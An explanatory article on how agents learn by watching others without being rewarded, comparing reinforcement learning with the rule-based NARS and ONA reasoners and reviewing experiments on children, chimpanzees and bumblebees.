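# Learning from observation without rewards: how an agent can predict and imitate another agent's goal-directed behaviour

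## What is learning by observation, and how does it differ from learning from reward?

Learning by observation means acquiring knowledge or a skill by watching another agent act. Psychologists study it in children and animals, mostly as social learning, and artificial intelligence researchers try to build programs and robots that can do it. An apprentice who watches a locksmith open a door learns something about locks before touching one and without receiving a reward. Much of the research on how machines learn to act is instead based on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives numbers that measure how well it is doing. The two approaches differ in where the learner gets its information and often in what it stores, which matters a good deal when the learner has a new goal.

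### Agents, goals and rewards

An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a crow or a chess program. A goal is a state of affairs that the agent acts to bring about, and an intention is that goal together with the plan for reaching it. Two people with different intentions can walk into a kitchen in exactly the same way, one to make tea and the other to look for a phone. An onlooker who knows their intentions can predict what each will do next. A policy specifies the action an agent will take, or the probability of each action, in every situation it may meet.

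In this field, reward is a number that a learner receives after it acts, and a reinforcement learner adjusts its policy to collect as much reward as possible over time. If the number is higher than the learner expected, it becomes more likely to repeat the action in that situation; if the number is lower, it becomes less likely to. Reward often comes late (a chess program may get its only reward at the end of the game), so many reinforcement learners also keep estimates, called values, of how much reward will follow in the long run from each action in each situation. A learner also has to spend some of its time on actions that look worse than the best it knows, because it cannot find out about an action it never takes.

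A goal describes the outcome an agent should bring about, while a reward only ranks outcomes. The Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) is Pei Wang's design for a program that must reason and learn with too little knowledge and too few resources. In NARS, a goal is a statement for the system to make true, such as "this door is open" (Wang, Li and Hammer, 2018, *Self in NARS, an AGI System*).

### The lever and the gate

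Suppose an observer watches another agent, the demonstrator, press a lever to open a barred gate, go through and take some food. The observer is thirsty rather than hungry, and it can see water through the bars of the same gate. The demonstrator need not intend to teach anyone.

The observer has not acted yet, so it has received no reward. *How to translate third-person into first-person?* (Ortega, 2024) lists what learning from reward requires: a context, the learner's own behaviour in it, and consequences that reinforce or punish that behaviour. The observer has the context, but the behaviour and its consequences are another agent's.

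The word "reward" could still refer to several things here, and claims about learning "without reward" become confusing when its meaning shifts. A reward to the learner would be a number that the observer received for something it did, and there is none. The food is a good outcome for the demonstrator, which the observer only sees. The water is a goal that the observer already had before the demonstrator came near the lever. Learning by observation rules out only the reward to the learner.

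Seeing a demonstrator get a good outcome can partly substitute for receiving a reward, an effect psychologists call vicarious reinforcement. *Developmental Changes in Learning* describes how to calculate it. The observer compares what the demonstrator received with what it expected the action to yield, then moves its own stored value for the action part of the way towards what it saw. For example, if the observer expected nothing from pressing the lever, counts the food as 1 and moves three tenths of the way, its value for pressing becomes 0.3. This value is useful to a hungry observer, but a thirsty one needs a value based on water instead of food.

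The method also fails when the observer cannot see what the demonstrator gets. *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* (Collette, Pauli and colleagues, 2017) tested this case. Its 43 participants first learned which foods other agents liked, including one agent whose tastes were the opposite of their own. They then watched these agents choose between slot machines that paid out food, without seeing which food came out. On some trials the participants chose a machine themselves, knowing that one of these choices, drawn at random, would decide what they got to eat at the end. So they had a goal but received no reward while learning. They did somewhat worse overall after watching the agent with opposite tastes, but they picked the best machine for themselves about as often as after watching the agent who shared their tastes.

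Watching may also change what the observer wants, though this is hard to distinguish from learning. *On the origin of the reward function* discusses an experiment by Najar and colleagues in which people chose between two visual cues that paid money with different probabilities. On some trials they watched a confederate choose but didn't see the outcome, and this shifted their own choices towards the confederate's. Perhaps they had come to value the cue itself, or perhaps they had only come to believe that it paid. The data fit both explanations because the cues always stood for money. The thirsty observer needs only a belief about what the lever does, and doesn't have to start wanting food.

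In practice people mix the two sources. In *Heterogeneity in strategy use during arbitration between experiential and observational learning* (2024), Charpentier, Wu and colleagues had 619 people watch a partner pick a box to get a coloured token, and then choose a token themselves for points. The participants knew that the partner knew which colour was worth more. When their own recent points favoured one colour and the partner's behaviour favoured the other, they followed the partner about half the time.

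### Predicting, imitating, emulating and inferring an intention

An observer can use what it has seen in several ways, the least demanding of which is to predict what the demonstrator will do. A shopkeeper who has noticed that a customer buys bread every Friday can put a loaf aside without knowing why the customer wants it or wanting to buy bread.

Imitation is reproducing the demonstrator's actions. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (2024) describes an experiment by Horner and colleagues in which chimpanzees watched a person use a tool to get a reward out of a puzzle box. When the box was opaque and they could not see what the tool did inside, the chimpanzees reproduced all the actions they had seen. Some authors define imitation more narrowly, as in *Social learning in humans and other animals*, where an imitator adopts the demonstrator's goal as well as the sequence of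 actions. The broader definition, which requires only copied actions, suits machines better because a program can copy a movement without representing a goal.

Emulation is pursuing the demonstrator's goal or outcome by whatever means suit the observer. *Evidence for Emulation in Chimpanzees in Social Settings* reports on a task in which a peanut lies out of reach in a tube and floats up when an ape adds water. Some chimpanzees that had failed on their own succeeded after a demonstration with a water bottle. It showed them the result and the goal but not the action they would need, which they worked out themselves. Chimpanzees that also saw the action did no better.

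An observer can emulate a demonstrator without attributing a goal to it. *Social transmission of tool use and tool manufacture in Goffin cockatoos*, drawing on earlier classifications, distinguishes goal emulation, in which the observer attributes a goal to the demonstrator, from result emulation, in which the observer only brings about the same result. An observer may also learn only how the objects behave, for instance that a tool moved in a certain way drags food along with it. Much of what the thirsty observer can use is knowledge of this last kind.

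Inferring an intention means working out which goal and plan would explain the behaviour. *What's Special about Human Imitation?* summarises a study in which Gergely, Bekkering and Király showed 14-month-old infants an adult switching on a light panel with her forehead. The infants used their foreheads too if her hands had been resting free on the table, but used their hands if hers had been covered by a cloth she had wrapped around herself. The common interpretation is that the infants considered why she had used her forehead, and did not treat it as part of what she was trying to do when her covered hands left her no choice.

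If the observer at the gate imitates the demonstrator to the end, it finishes at the food. It also finishes there if it emulates the demonstrator's final goal, perhaps by a better route. To reach the water, it has to take one step from the demonstrator's plan, opening the gate, and use it for its own goal.

### From watching to doing in four steps

The observer first forms a predictive rule, a revisable belief that a certain outcome follows when an agent takes a certain action in a certain condition. Here the rule is that if the gate is closed and the demonstrator presses the lever, the gate opens. One observation supports the rule only weakly, and NARS gives each belief a truth value that records how much evidence supports it. The observer must also identify the relevant events. If the demonstrator scratched its ear just before pressing the lever, a single demonstration gives equal support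 to the rule "scratching opens the gate".

The next step is to infer the intention. The demonstrator pressed the lever to open the gate, and wanted the gate open to get at the food. An observer that understands this can predict that the demonstrator will leave the lever alone when the food is gone or the gate is already open. It also has a reason to discount the scratching. The observer could reach the water without this step, since the rule about the gate holds whatever the demonstrator wanted. Inferring the intention is more useful when the demonstration fails. If the gate jams and the demonstrator keeps pushing the lever and looking at the bars, the observer can guess what the lever is for without having seen it work.

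So far the rule concerns only the demonstrator. To use it, the observer generalises by variable binding. It replaces the demonstrator with a variable, so that the rule reads "if the gate is closed and *someone* presses the lever, the gate opens", and then substitutes itself for the variable. Wang and his co-authors ran a small example in OpenNARS, an implementation of NARS. The program receives the statements that Michael sells a car and that Michael gets rich. It derives, with low confidence, that whoever sells a car gets rich afterwards. When it later receives the goal of being rich itself, it derives the goal of selling a car.

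The car example also shows why the observer must finally test the rule by acting. Selling a car seldom makes anybody rich, but the program gives up the idea only as it meets sales that bring no wealth. When the observer acts, it makes an intervention, which means that it sets something by its own action instead of seeing it happen. Seeing an event and causing it can have different results, because the demonstrator may have known something that the observer does not, a problem that Ortega treats at length. Perhaps the lever works only while a small lamp is lit, and only the demonstrator could see the lamp. The observer would then have seen every press open the gate, while its own presses often fail. The result of such a test is evidence rather than reward, because a gate that stays shut weakens the rule whether or not the observer was thirsty.

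### Why a rule can serve a new goal

Suppose a reinforcement learner has trained in the same enclosure by trial and error, with a reward of 1 for reaching the food and 0 for anything else. Each step of delay reduces a value by a tenth. Its table of values contains the numbers below, shown next to the rules an agent could have formed about the same events.

| Situation | Action | Value, with food as the reward | Rule |
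|---|---|---|---|
| Gate closed | Press lever | 0.9 | The gate opens |
| Gate open | Walk to food | 1 | The agent is at the food |
| Gate open | Walk to water | 0 | The agent is at the water |

Then the reward changes, so that water gives a reward of 1 and food gives 0. The learner still presses the lever, which is right, and still walks to the food, which is now wrong. The number 0.9 does not record that pressing was good because it opened a gate, or that the gate mattered because of the food. Suppose each visit moves the stored value halfway towards the reward just received. The value for food then falls from 1 to 0.5, then to 0.25, but never reaches the 0 stored for water, so the learner will keep visiting the food unless it sometimes moves at random.

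An agent with the rules can work backwards from the water. To get there it must walk through an open gate, and pressing the lever opens the gate, so it presses the lever. In *Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory*, Hammer (2022) argues that knowledge must be independent of an agent's current goals to transfer to new ones, and that rules of the form "condition and action lead to outcome" meet this requirement. The program that Hammer tested, OpenNARS for Applications (ONA), looks up the rules whose outcome is its current goal. If none of them justifies an immediate action, it adopts their conditions as subgoals and repeats the search. Hammer's experiments kept the goal fixed for a fair comparison with a reinforcement learner, so they do not measure the advantage of being able to switch goals. The argument for that advantage is based on the form of the stored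 knowledge.

That form has to be detailed enough. An observer that noted only "press the lever, get food", and left out the gate, would have a good rule for getting food but could not apply it to water.

Reinforcement learning falls on both sides of this contrast. In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) distinguish model-free learners, which store long-run values, from model-based learners, which store the next state that each action leads to and, separately, the reward found there. A model-based learner can turn to the water as soon as it knows that the reward has moved, much as the rule-holder does, though it needs more computation than a model-free learner at the moment of choice. The psychologist Edward Tolman's maze experiments tested animals for the same ability. In the latent-learning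 version, an animal first explores a maze with no reward in it, then finds out where the experimenter has put one, and is tested on whether it takes the shortest path straight away. Animals can often adapt in this way without retraining, though sometimes they persist in the old habit.

There is also a cheaper remedy, which keeps the tables but uses more of them. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, start from an experiment in which rats learned that one lever went with sugar juice and another with unpleasantly salty water. When the experimenters induced a state like salt deprivation, which the rats had never been in before, the animals went to the salt lever immediately. A learner with a single table of values would have avoided that lever until it had tasted the salt again. Millidge and colleagues propose that an animal learns a separate set of values for each kind of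 reward and adds them up, weighting each by its present need:

value = (hunger × value for food) + (thirst × value for water)

When thirst rises and hunger falls, the ranking of actions changes immediately, without rules or planning. A learner of this kind inside the enclosure could switch from food to water if it had already visited the water and recorded what it found, but the observer outside has never been inside the enclosure and so has no such record.

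## Do animals and children learn by watching, without being rewarded?

Children, chimpanzees and bumblebees can learn an action by watching, before receiving any reward for performing it. But most of the experiments used rewards, often to train the demonstrator or to get the observers to show what they had learned. How strongly each result supports learning without reward depends on who received the reward and when.

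### Learning an act and performing it

In 1941 the psychologists Miller and Dollard proposed that people learn to imitate the way they learn anything else, by performing the act and receiving a reward for it. Albert Bandura challenged this view with an experiment published in 1965. Children watched a film of an adult attacking a Bobo doll, a large inflatable toy. One version ended with someone rewarding the adult, another with someone punishing the adult, and a third with neither. Each child then spent time alone with the doll, without instructions. The children who had seen the punishment copied fewer attacks than the other two groups.

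Bandura then offered all the children stickers and juice for every act they could reproduce, and the difference disappeared. *Albert Bandura*, an account from the University of Texas at El Paso, draws the usual conclusion that the children who saw the punishment had learned as much as the others but held back. The rewards cannot have taught them the acts, because a child had to perform an act before getting a reward for it. A Macmillan textbook compares this result with the latent learning in Tolman's mazes.

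The film without consequences gives the simplest evidence, because the children copied the attacks even though neither they nor the adult was rewarded or punished. Bandura noted that the differences between the groups came mainly from the girls, so the effect of seeing a punishment is less general than textbook summaries suggest.

### Bees that improved on what they saw

In *Bumblebees show cognitive flexibility by improving on an observed complex behavior* (2017), Loukola, Perry and colleagues gave bumblebees a task unlike anything they do when foraging. To get sugar water, a bee had to move a ball about its own size to the centre of a platform. The researchers had already taught the bees where the ball belonged, so the bees only had to learn how to get it there.

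For the demonstrations the researchers put three yellow balls on the platform and glued down the two nearest the centre. One group of bees watched a trained bee roll the farthest ball to the centre and drink its sugar water. A second group saw a hidden magnet pull the ball to the centre, and then got sugar water themselves. Bees in the third group saw no movement and simply found a ball already in the centre, with sugar water available. The Los Angeles Times' *Even bumblebees can learn to use tools, scientists show* (2017) gives the results of the test that followed:

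| What the bee had seen | Successful trials | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| A trained bee moving the ball | 99% | 47 seconds |
| The ball moving by itself | 78% | 84 seconds |
| The ball already in the centre | 34% | 96 seconds |

Every bee could earn sugar water during the test, and the two less successful groups had also drunk some in the demonstration phase. Sugar therefore doesn't explain why the first group did best. However, the groups were small. *Bumblebees see how to sink ball in goal, then do it better* (Milius, 2017) reports that ten bees watched the trained bee, which scored three times in front of each.

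In the test all three balls were loose and the nearest one was black. Most of the successful bees moved the black ball, although the trained bee had only moved the farthest yellow one. In an earlier part of the study, bees that had watched a plastic model push the ball forwards preferred to walk backwards and pull it. This is emulation, since the bees used easier means to produce the result they had seen.

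It is less clear that the bees understood what the demonstrator was trying to do. A bee that already knows where the ball belongs has most of what it needs to solve the task once it sees that balls can move. The magnet result supports this simpler explanation, because success rose from 34% to 78% when a magnet moved the ball and there was no other bee whose goal they could understand. The movement may not have been new either, since bumblebees ordinarily drag nesting material backwards, as the bee researcher Dave Goulson told Milius. Bennett Galef, who studies social learning, said it was still a puzzle how the bees solved the problem, and wanted to know how untrained bees react to a ball.

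### Behaviour too hard to invent alone

Since some bees moved the ball without a demonstration, watching may only have sped up a discovery they could have made alone. Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, therefore designed a harder task. To reach sugar water in the puzzle box, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way and then push a red tab, which turned the lid. Pushing the blue tab gave no reward by itself. Three colonies had access to closed boxes without a demonstrator, two for 12 days and one for 24, and no bee opened a box.

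Even the demonstrators learned the first step only because the researchers temporarily put sugar water under the blue tab. The 15 observers never got sugar water there. Each foraged alongside a demonstrator for 30 to 40 sessions, and afterwards the experimenter opened a box for it to feed from, to keep it interested. When tested alone, five of the 15 then opened a box with no sugar inside. They had spent at most 13.3 hours with the boxes, compared with 36 or 72 hours for the colonies without a demonstrator.

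All five successful bees had learned from demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement. The five observers whose demonstrators pushed the tabs separately all failed. Observers often walked so close behind a squeezing demonstrator that they made the same movement themselves. Bridges and colleagues suggest that this may have brought the first step close enough to the sugar for the bees to associate the two, so imitation would not have been needed. Successful observers tended to follow their demonstrators more, but with so few bees the difference was not statistically significant.

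Chimpanzees have passed a similar test. Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues installed a kind of vending machine in two enclosures at a Zambian sanctuary (*Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, 2024). To release food, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open while putting the ball in, and push it shut. None of the 66 chimpanzees did this in three months, though they clearly wanted the food, and each group once broke off the lid and took the peanuts. The researchers then trained one female in each group to use the machine, and 14 others learned to use it over the next 39 two-hour sessions.

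No group continued without a demonstrator, so the 14 chimpanzees that learned might only have needed more time. But the order in which they learned matched who had been near whom during successful attempts, and a statistical model without social learning received only 0.6% of the support. Watching wasn't enough for every chimpanzee, since Rachel learned after seeing nine successes while Maggie saw 289 and never managed one. Food rewarded every success and no doubt encouraged the successful chimpanzees to continue, but it cannot explain how they solved the machine the first time.

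Other skills have not spread in this way. In *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn…*, an experimenter demonstrated in stages how to produce sharp stone tools and cut with them, beginning with how cutting a rope opened a box, but the chimpanzees did not learn to make or use the tools from watching.

### Copying the action or pursuing the goal

To tell imitation from emulation, experimenters design tasks in which copying an action and pursuing its goal lead to different behaviour. In *A computational model of social-learning mechanisms*, Lopes, Melo and colleagues describe an experiment in which infants watched an adult make a toy mouse hop or slide across a table. If the mouse ended up in a little house, the infants seldom copied the hopping and just moved the mouse. When there was no house, they were much more likely to make it hop, presumably because the hopping now seemed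 to be the goal.

In Andrew Meltzoff's 1995 study, 18-month-olds watched an adult try to do something and fail. The infants then produced the result the adult had been aiming at, although they had not seen it happen. *The Understanding of Intentions, Desires and Beliefs in Young Children* describes a later version of the task, in which an experimenter tries three times to drop a string of beads into a cup, misses each time, and hands the beads and cup to the child. A child who copied only the movements would also miss. But a child may put the beads in the cup simply because it is a container. Researchers can check for this with a comparison group that handles the same objects without seeing the attempts, though this does not rule out that the adult's movements merely drew attention to the beads and the cup together.

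Knowing what an adult wants also seems to help infants learn a new way to reach a goal. In *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn How to Use a Tool by Observation?*, 70 infants aged 16 months, in five groups of 14, had the chance to fetch a toy car with a rake. Some had first seen an adult reach for the car and say she couldn't get it before picking up the rake. According to *Infants' Understanding and Production of Goal-Directed Actions*, infants who were shown the adult's intention first were more likely to learn to use the tool than those who saw only an ordinary demonstration.

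In a 2002 study by Gergely, Bekkering and Király, infants watched an adult switch on a lamp with her forehead. Lopes and colleagues report that 69% of the infants copied the use of the forehead when her hands had been free, and 21% did when she had been holding a blanket around herself. Gergely's group suggested that infants who saw free hands may have inferred that using the head had some advantage. Lopes and colleagues reply that the infants need not have thought about advantages. They may only have noticed that she chose her head when she could have used her hand, and they may have inferred that her goal was to touch the lamp rather than light it. The blanket also made the two demonstrations look different, and it may have distracted some infants from what her head was doing.

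Children sometimes copy steps that plainly do nothing. In a 2005 study, Horner and Whiten showed chimpanzees and children how to get a reward out of a puzzle box. The demonstrator first pushed a stick into a hole in the top, which had no effect, and then into a hole in the front, which released the reward. The chimpanzees copied every action when the box was opaque, but mostly left out the useless step when the box was transparent and they could see inside. Children aged three and four kept copying both steps even with the transparent box.

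Psychologists call this over-imitation and disagree about its cause. The children may believe the step does something they can't see, copy for social reasons, or tend to imitate automatically. One finding favours a social cause. Three-year-olds who saw only the demonstrator's hands and the box, on a video screen, tended to go straight for the reward. The box worked the same way, although the screen may also have made the demonstration harder to follow. Children also copied less when they had an urgent reason to finish the task.

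### A model with three weights

Lopes and colleagues wanted to know how little an observer needs in order to behave in these different ways. Their program gives every possible action three scores, for how well it suits the observer's own preferences (usually the least effort), how well it reproduces the end result, and how well it fits the intention behind the demonstration. To find the intention, the program asks which goal would make the demonstrator's actions most likely. It then adds the scores, with weights b, e and i that sum to 1:

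total = (b × own preference) + (e × end result) + (i × inferred intention)

For the lamp, we can use made-up scores of 0 or 1 and made-up weights of 0.2 for preference, 0.3 for the end result and 0.5 for intention. Using a hand is easier, so the hand scores 1 for preference and the head 0. Both light the lamp, so both score 1 for the end result. If the adult's hands were free, she could have used them but didn't, so the head scores 1 for intention and the hand 0. The head then has the higher weighted total, 0.8 to 0.5. If she was holding the blanket, her choice doesn't show which she preferred, so both score 1 for intention and the hand has the higher total, 1.0 to 0.8.

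The program reproduced the main pattern of the mouse, lamp and puzzle-box experiments over a range of weights. With the opaque puzzle box, the program has no information that the front hole is enough, so it copies both steps whatever the weights are. With the transparent box, it copies the useless step more often as the weight on intention rises. Lopes and colleagues suggest that children put more weight on intention than chimpanzees do.

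This shows that a large difference in behaviour does not require two different mechanisms. It does not explain why children care so much about the demonstrator's intention, because the researchers set the weights. They also give the program all its actions and their effects in advance, except for the effects they hide from it. The program therefore models the choice between copying and emulating, but not how an observer learns what a lever does.

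### What adults do

Levy, Roberts-Gaal and Cushman, in *No Evidence for Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Social Learning Strategies*, tested the same choice in adults with a fishing game. They recruited 300 people and analysed data from 226. Players knew how often each of three boats caught each kind of fish, but not which kind was currently worth points. They could find out only by watching a virtual mentor who knew and always chose the better of the two boats available.

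Suppose boat A catches the valuable fish 20% of the time, boat B 80% and boat C never. The player sees the mentor choose A over C, then B over C, then A over C again, and must now choose between A and B. A player who copies the mentor's most frequent or most recent choice takes A, while one who has worked out which fish the mentor wants takes B and sees that the mentor took A only when B was unavailable.

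Choices fitted the inferred goal in 62% of these trials. In the model that best described all the choices, people mostly pursued the mentor's goal but sometimes just repeated the mentor's last choice. Levy and colleagues had expected people to make the extra effort of inferring the goal when more was at stake, but multiplying the points by ten made no difference. They suspect that the inference was too easy to be worth avoiding, since players already knew what each boat caught. In an earlier model by Charpentier and colleagues, people imitate when they cannot find a reliable goal behind what they see.

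Players saw their earnings only at the end of each block of 17 trials, so they could not use points to learn which choice had been right. They still had a reason to try, because their bonus, up to $3.50, depended on the points.

### How much of the learning depended on reward?

Earlier rewards may still explain why an observer pays attention to others or copies them. Bees that watch through a screen as others choose flowers get no reward while watching, but what they saw guides their own choices later, when no other bee is present. In *Observational Conditioning in Flower Choice Copying by Bumblebees (Bombus terrestris)*, Avarguès-Weber and Chittka (2014) suggest that a bee that has often fed beside other bees comes to associate them with nectar, and then transfers this association to the flower they sit on. If so, the bee can learn about a particular flower without a reward only because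 of rewards it received in the past.

Similarly, children may copy without a reward because adults have often rewarded them for copying before. Texas Wesleyan University's *Biological explanations of observational learning* objects that this hardly explains why children copy a new act at first sight, or why they copy some people and not others. Even if past rewards explain a child's readiness to copy, the children in Bandura's study still had to learn the particular attacks from the film.

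Animals do not always learn by watching. In *Observing a trained demonstrator influences associative appetitive learning in rats*, rats watched a trained rat respond to a light that signalled food. The observers did not learn the connection between the light and the food by watching, even when they could see the food, but watching did change how they behaved once their own training began.

Watching others can also change what a learner finds rewarding. *Cultural Incentive Learning* describes an experiment in which children aged three to five received a plastic disc for each correct answer, but the discs did not improve their performance. After the children had seen other children receive the discs, getting one improved their performance on a new task. They had apparently come to want the discs because other children seemed to want them.

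The experiments therefore give good evidence that an observer can learn a particular action, or a way to reach a result, without being rewarded for it. None of them tested an observer that had never received a reward for anything, and such a test seems hard to run with children or bees. The experiments also do not show exactly what the successful observers learned. A bee that pushes the blue tab may know that this frees the red one, or may only have learned a movement that leads to sugar.

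## How does a reasoning system turn what it watches into predictions?

A NARS program uses events and their times to derive rules such as "if the demonstrator presses the lever, the gate opens". It stores each belief as a statement with two numbers, so its designers can read what it learned from a demonstration and recalculate how well the evidence supports it, whereas researchers can only infer from a bee's behaviour what it has learned.

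### Events and beliefs

An event in NARS is a statement that holds at a particular time, written in a formal language called Narsese. In the lever and gate example, "the demonstrator presses the lever" is an event at step 1 and "the gate opens" is an event at step 2. According to Hammer and Lofthouse in *‘OpenNARS for Applications’*, ONA also stores a truth value with each event, a priority that affects how soon the program works on it, and a record of the inputs that its evidence came from.

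NARS has limited resources and new input may arrive at any moment, so it considers only a few items at a time and forgets many others. It also never has all the evidence, so it must be able to revise any of its beliefs. Wang (2021) explains in *A Unified Model of Reasoning and Learning* that NARS is called "non-axiomatic" because it has no axioms, which are statements that no new experience can overturn. According to Wang (2025) in *A Logical Model of Intelligence*, the program's beliefs summarise its own experience. Two programs that watched different demonstrations can therefore hold different beliefs about the same lever, even if each correctly summarises its own evidence.

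### Measuring the evidence for a rule

Let w+ be the amount of evidence that supports a rule, and w the total amount for and against it. The truth value consists of a frequency f and a confidence c:

f = w+ / w

c = w / (w + 1)

The 1 in the second formula stands for one more observation. Confidence is the share of the evidence that the program would already have had once that observation came in, so it approaches 1 but never reaches it. To compare rules, the program combines the two numbers into an expectation, which estimates how often the rule will be right:

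expectation = c × (f − 1/2) + 1/2

If every press that the observer sees counts as one unit of evidence, the rule that pressing the lever opens the gate gets these values:

| What the observer has seen | Frequency | Confidence | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No presses | none | 0 | 0.50 |
| One press, gate stayed shut | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| One press, gate opened | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Ten presses, gate opened nine times | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
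| Three presses, gate opened every time | 1 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

A long record with one failure ranks above a single success but below three successes in a row. The table also distinguishes ignorance from disbelief, as Xu (2026) does in *Anti-Goal Reasoning*. A statement the program has no evidence about has confidence 0, while one it has found to be false has frequency 0 and confidence above 0.

The expectation simplifies to (w+ + 1/2) / (w + 1), which is the success rate the observer would calculate if it had seen one extra press that half succeeded. Hammer considers it an advantage that the program can avoid favouring lucky rules without assuming a prior probability distribution, which is a guess about how reliable rules are before any evidence comes in. But for whole observations, adding the half-success gives the same result as a Bayesian estimate that starts from a common prior, the Jeffreys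 prior.

### From two events to a rule

ONA forms new rules by temporal induction. It keeps the latest events in a short window, and when event B follows event A within that window, it creates the rule "A, then B". In Narsese, the rule about the gate is roughly "lever pressed =/> gate open", where the arrow means that the second event follows the first.

Observations are seldom certain, so one sighting gives less than one unit of evidence. By default, NARS assigns an input a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9. If the press and the opening both have these values, the sighting provides 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 units of evidence, all in favour of the rule. The rule's confidence is then 0.81/1.81, or about 0.45. Even two certain events would provide only one unit, so one sighting alone cannot give a rule a confidence above one half.

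Xu (2023), in *A Brain-Inspired Sequence Learning Model based on a Logic*, gives the formula for events that the program is less sure of:

w = (frequency of A) × (confidence in A) × (confidence in B)

w+ = w × (frequency of B)

If the observer doubts that anyone pressed the lever, the sighting is weak evidence for or against the rule. If it clearly saw the press and saw the gate stay shut, the frequency of B is 0 and all the evidence counts against the rule. The same pair of events can also produce a rule that infers an earlier press from the open gate, which the program can use to explain what it finds.

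ONA also weakens evidence as the time between two events grows, multiplying the evidence by a fixed factor for every step. With a factor of 0.8, events one step apart give a rule with confidence 0.39, and events five steps apart give one with confidence 0.21. ONA can therefore link a cause to a delayed effect, but it gives more weight to events just before the effect.

The confidence may fall again before the program uses the rule. *NARS as an AGI*, an overview of the design, describes "eternalization", in which a judgement about one moment becomes evidence for a rule that holds at any time. If the 0.45 from the undiscounted example is treated as the amount of evidence for the timeless rule, that rule's confidence is 0.45/1.45, or 0.31, which is the figure OpenNARS printed for its rule about selling cars. Hammer's equations for ONA omit this step.

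### Adding up the sightings

When the observer sees another demonstration, the program forms the rule again and merges it with the old one. This merging, called revision, adds up the supporting evidence and the opposing evidence separately. Each successful demonstration adds 0.81 units of evidence, so confidence rises from 0.45 after the first to 0.62 after the second, 0.80 after the fifth and 0.89 after the tenth.

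NARS must not count the same sighting twice, which could easily happen if it reached one conclusion by two lines of reasoning. It therefore compares the records of where the evidence for each version of the conclusion came from, and adds the evidence together only if the sources are separate. If the records overlap, it keeps the better supported version.

A new observation changes a rule with little evidence more than one with a lot. If each observation counts as one unit of evidence, a failure after one success lowers the rule's frequency from 1 to 0.5, while a failure after nine successes lowers it only to 0.9. Hammer and Lofthouse contrast this with reinforcement learning, where the designer usually chooses how far each result moves a stored value and often reduces the step as time passes. The steps may then already be small when the learner meets a situation for only the second time.

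But strong rules can become too hard to change. If somebody rewires the gate after the observer has seen a hundred successes, it takes a hundred failures to bring the frequency down to one half. NARS has a partial remedy, a mental operation that lowers its confidence in one of its own beliefs, but it has to learn when to use it, which Wang and colleagues compare to learning any other action.

### When the predicted event fails to come

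Evidence against a rule is harder to collect, because a camera would not normally register a gate staying shut as an event. When someone presses the lever, NARS anticipates that the gate will open. If the gate stays shut, NARS creates an event for the failed prediction and counts it against the rule.

It is hard to know how long to wait before counting a prediction as failed. ONA avoids setting a deadline by assuming failure from the start. As soon as the first event occurs, the program adds a small amount of negative evidence to the rule, and if the predicted event follows, it adds a larger amount of positive evidence. In a made-up example, the negative evidence is 0.1 units, and the rule has one earlier success and an expectation of 0.72. When the demonstrator presses the lever again, the expectation drops to 0.69. It stays there if nothing happens and rises to 0.78 if the gate opens. As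 a side effect, even a rule that never fails collects some negative evidence, so its frequency in this example would settle near 0.89.

Hammer (2025), in *Reasoning about succession*, admits that nobody has yet found a perfect way to handle anticipation with measured times, and proposes a simpler kind of rule for experiments, under which a prediction succeeds only if B is the next event after A. Pei Wang replied that what comes "next" depends on how finely one describes the events. If a bird lands between the press (A) and the opening of the gate (B), this counts as a failure under the new rule but still as a success under the ordinary rule, with somewhat less confidence because of the delay.

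### Why the program needs no reward

None of these formulas contains a reward or a goal. A reinforcement learner has to work out which of its earlier actions led to a single signal, the reward. Hammer and Lofthouse point out that NARS solves the same problem for every event it can predict. An observer at the gate can learn what happens before the gate opens, before the demonstrator eats and before the gate closes, whether or not it wants any of these things.

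Xu tested prediction on its own, using a related program that took no actions. The program received an endless stream of letters in which fixed sequences, such as A, B, C, D, E and X, B, C, D, Y, appeared between random letters. To predict whether E or Y would follow B, C and D, it had to remember whether the sequence began with A or X. Half of the letters were random, so it should have been able to predict at most about 50% of them. It came close to that with two sequences and did better with 20 longer ones.

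Xu attributes the excess to the program finding patterns in the random letters. Lucky guesses could also explain it, since the program often made two predictions at once and there were only 26 letters. When Xu used 1,000 kinds of event, the program made about one prediction at a time and its accuracy was again close to 50%. Under either explanation, the program learned the fixed sequences just by observing them.

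Goals affect what NARS remembers. According to Wang and colleagues, a belief that has helped satisfy a goal gains priority and tends to stay in memory longer. A thirsty observer may therefore remember the rule about the gate when one that isn't thirsty would forget it, but its thirst doesn't add evidence for the rule.

The calculation also does not depend on who or what caused an event. In Narsese, "John opened this door" and "I opened this door" have the same form, with a different name in one position. If the wind blows the gate open, "the wind blows" takes the place of the press. A NARS program in the bumblebees' position could have learned as well from the magnet that moved the ball as from the trained bee. The real bees did better after watching the trained bee than after watching the magnet, which these formulas alone would not predict. The program's rule about the lever still contains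 the demonstrator's name, so the observer needs variable binding before it can apply the rule to itself.

### The description of the scene

Temporal induction can only connect events that already have names. If the observer's camera software outputs "demonstrator near lever" but has no term for pressing it, the program will learn that standing near the lever opens the gate. In Hammer's game experiments, ONA received events such as "ball left" and "ball right" as input, so it did not have to find the ball in an image.

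ONA's designers put other software in front of the reasoner. Its sensory channels turn signals into Narsese and can contain neural networks. In one test, a network identified shapes and whether they were filled in, and ONA then answered questions such as what was to the left of the unfilled circle, getting 80% right. Using a network makes the approach practical, but the network's training then determines which events ONA can learn about.

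An earlier design, described in Hammer's (2019) *Adaptive Neuro-Symbolic Network Agent*, replaced the terms with long strings of bits so that similar inputs could have similar codes. ONA kept much of that agent's handling of sensors and actions but went back to terms. Wang's (2024) *The Event Buffer of OpenNARS* presented a new input system meant to improve reasoning about sensory experience, but the system had produced no results at the time.

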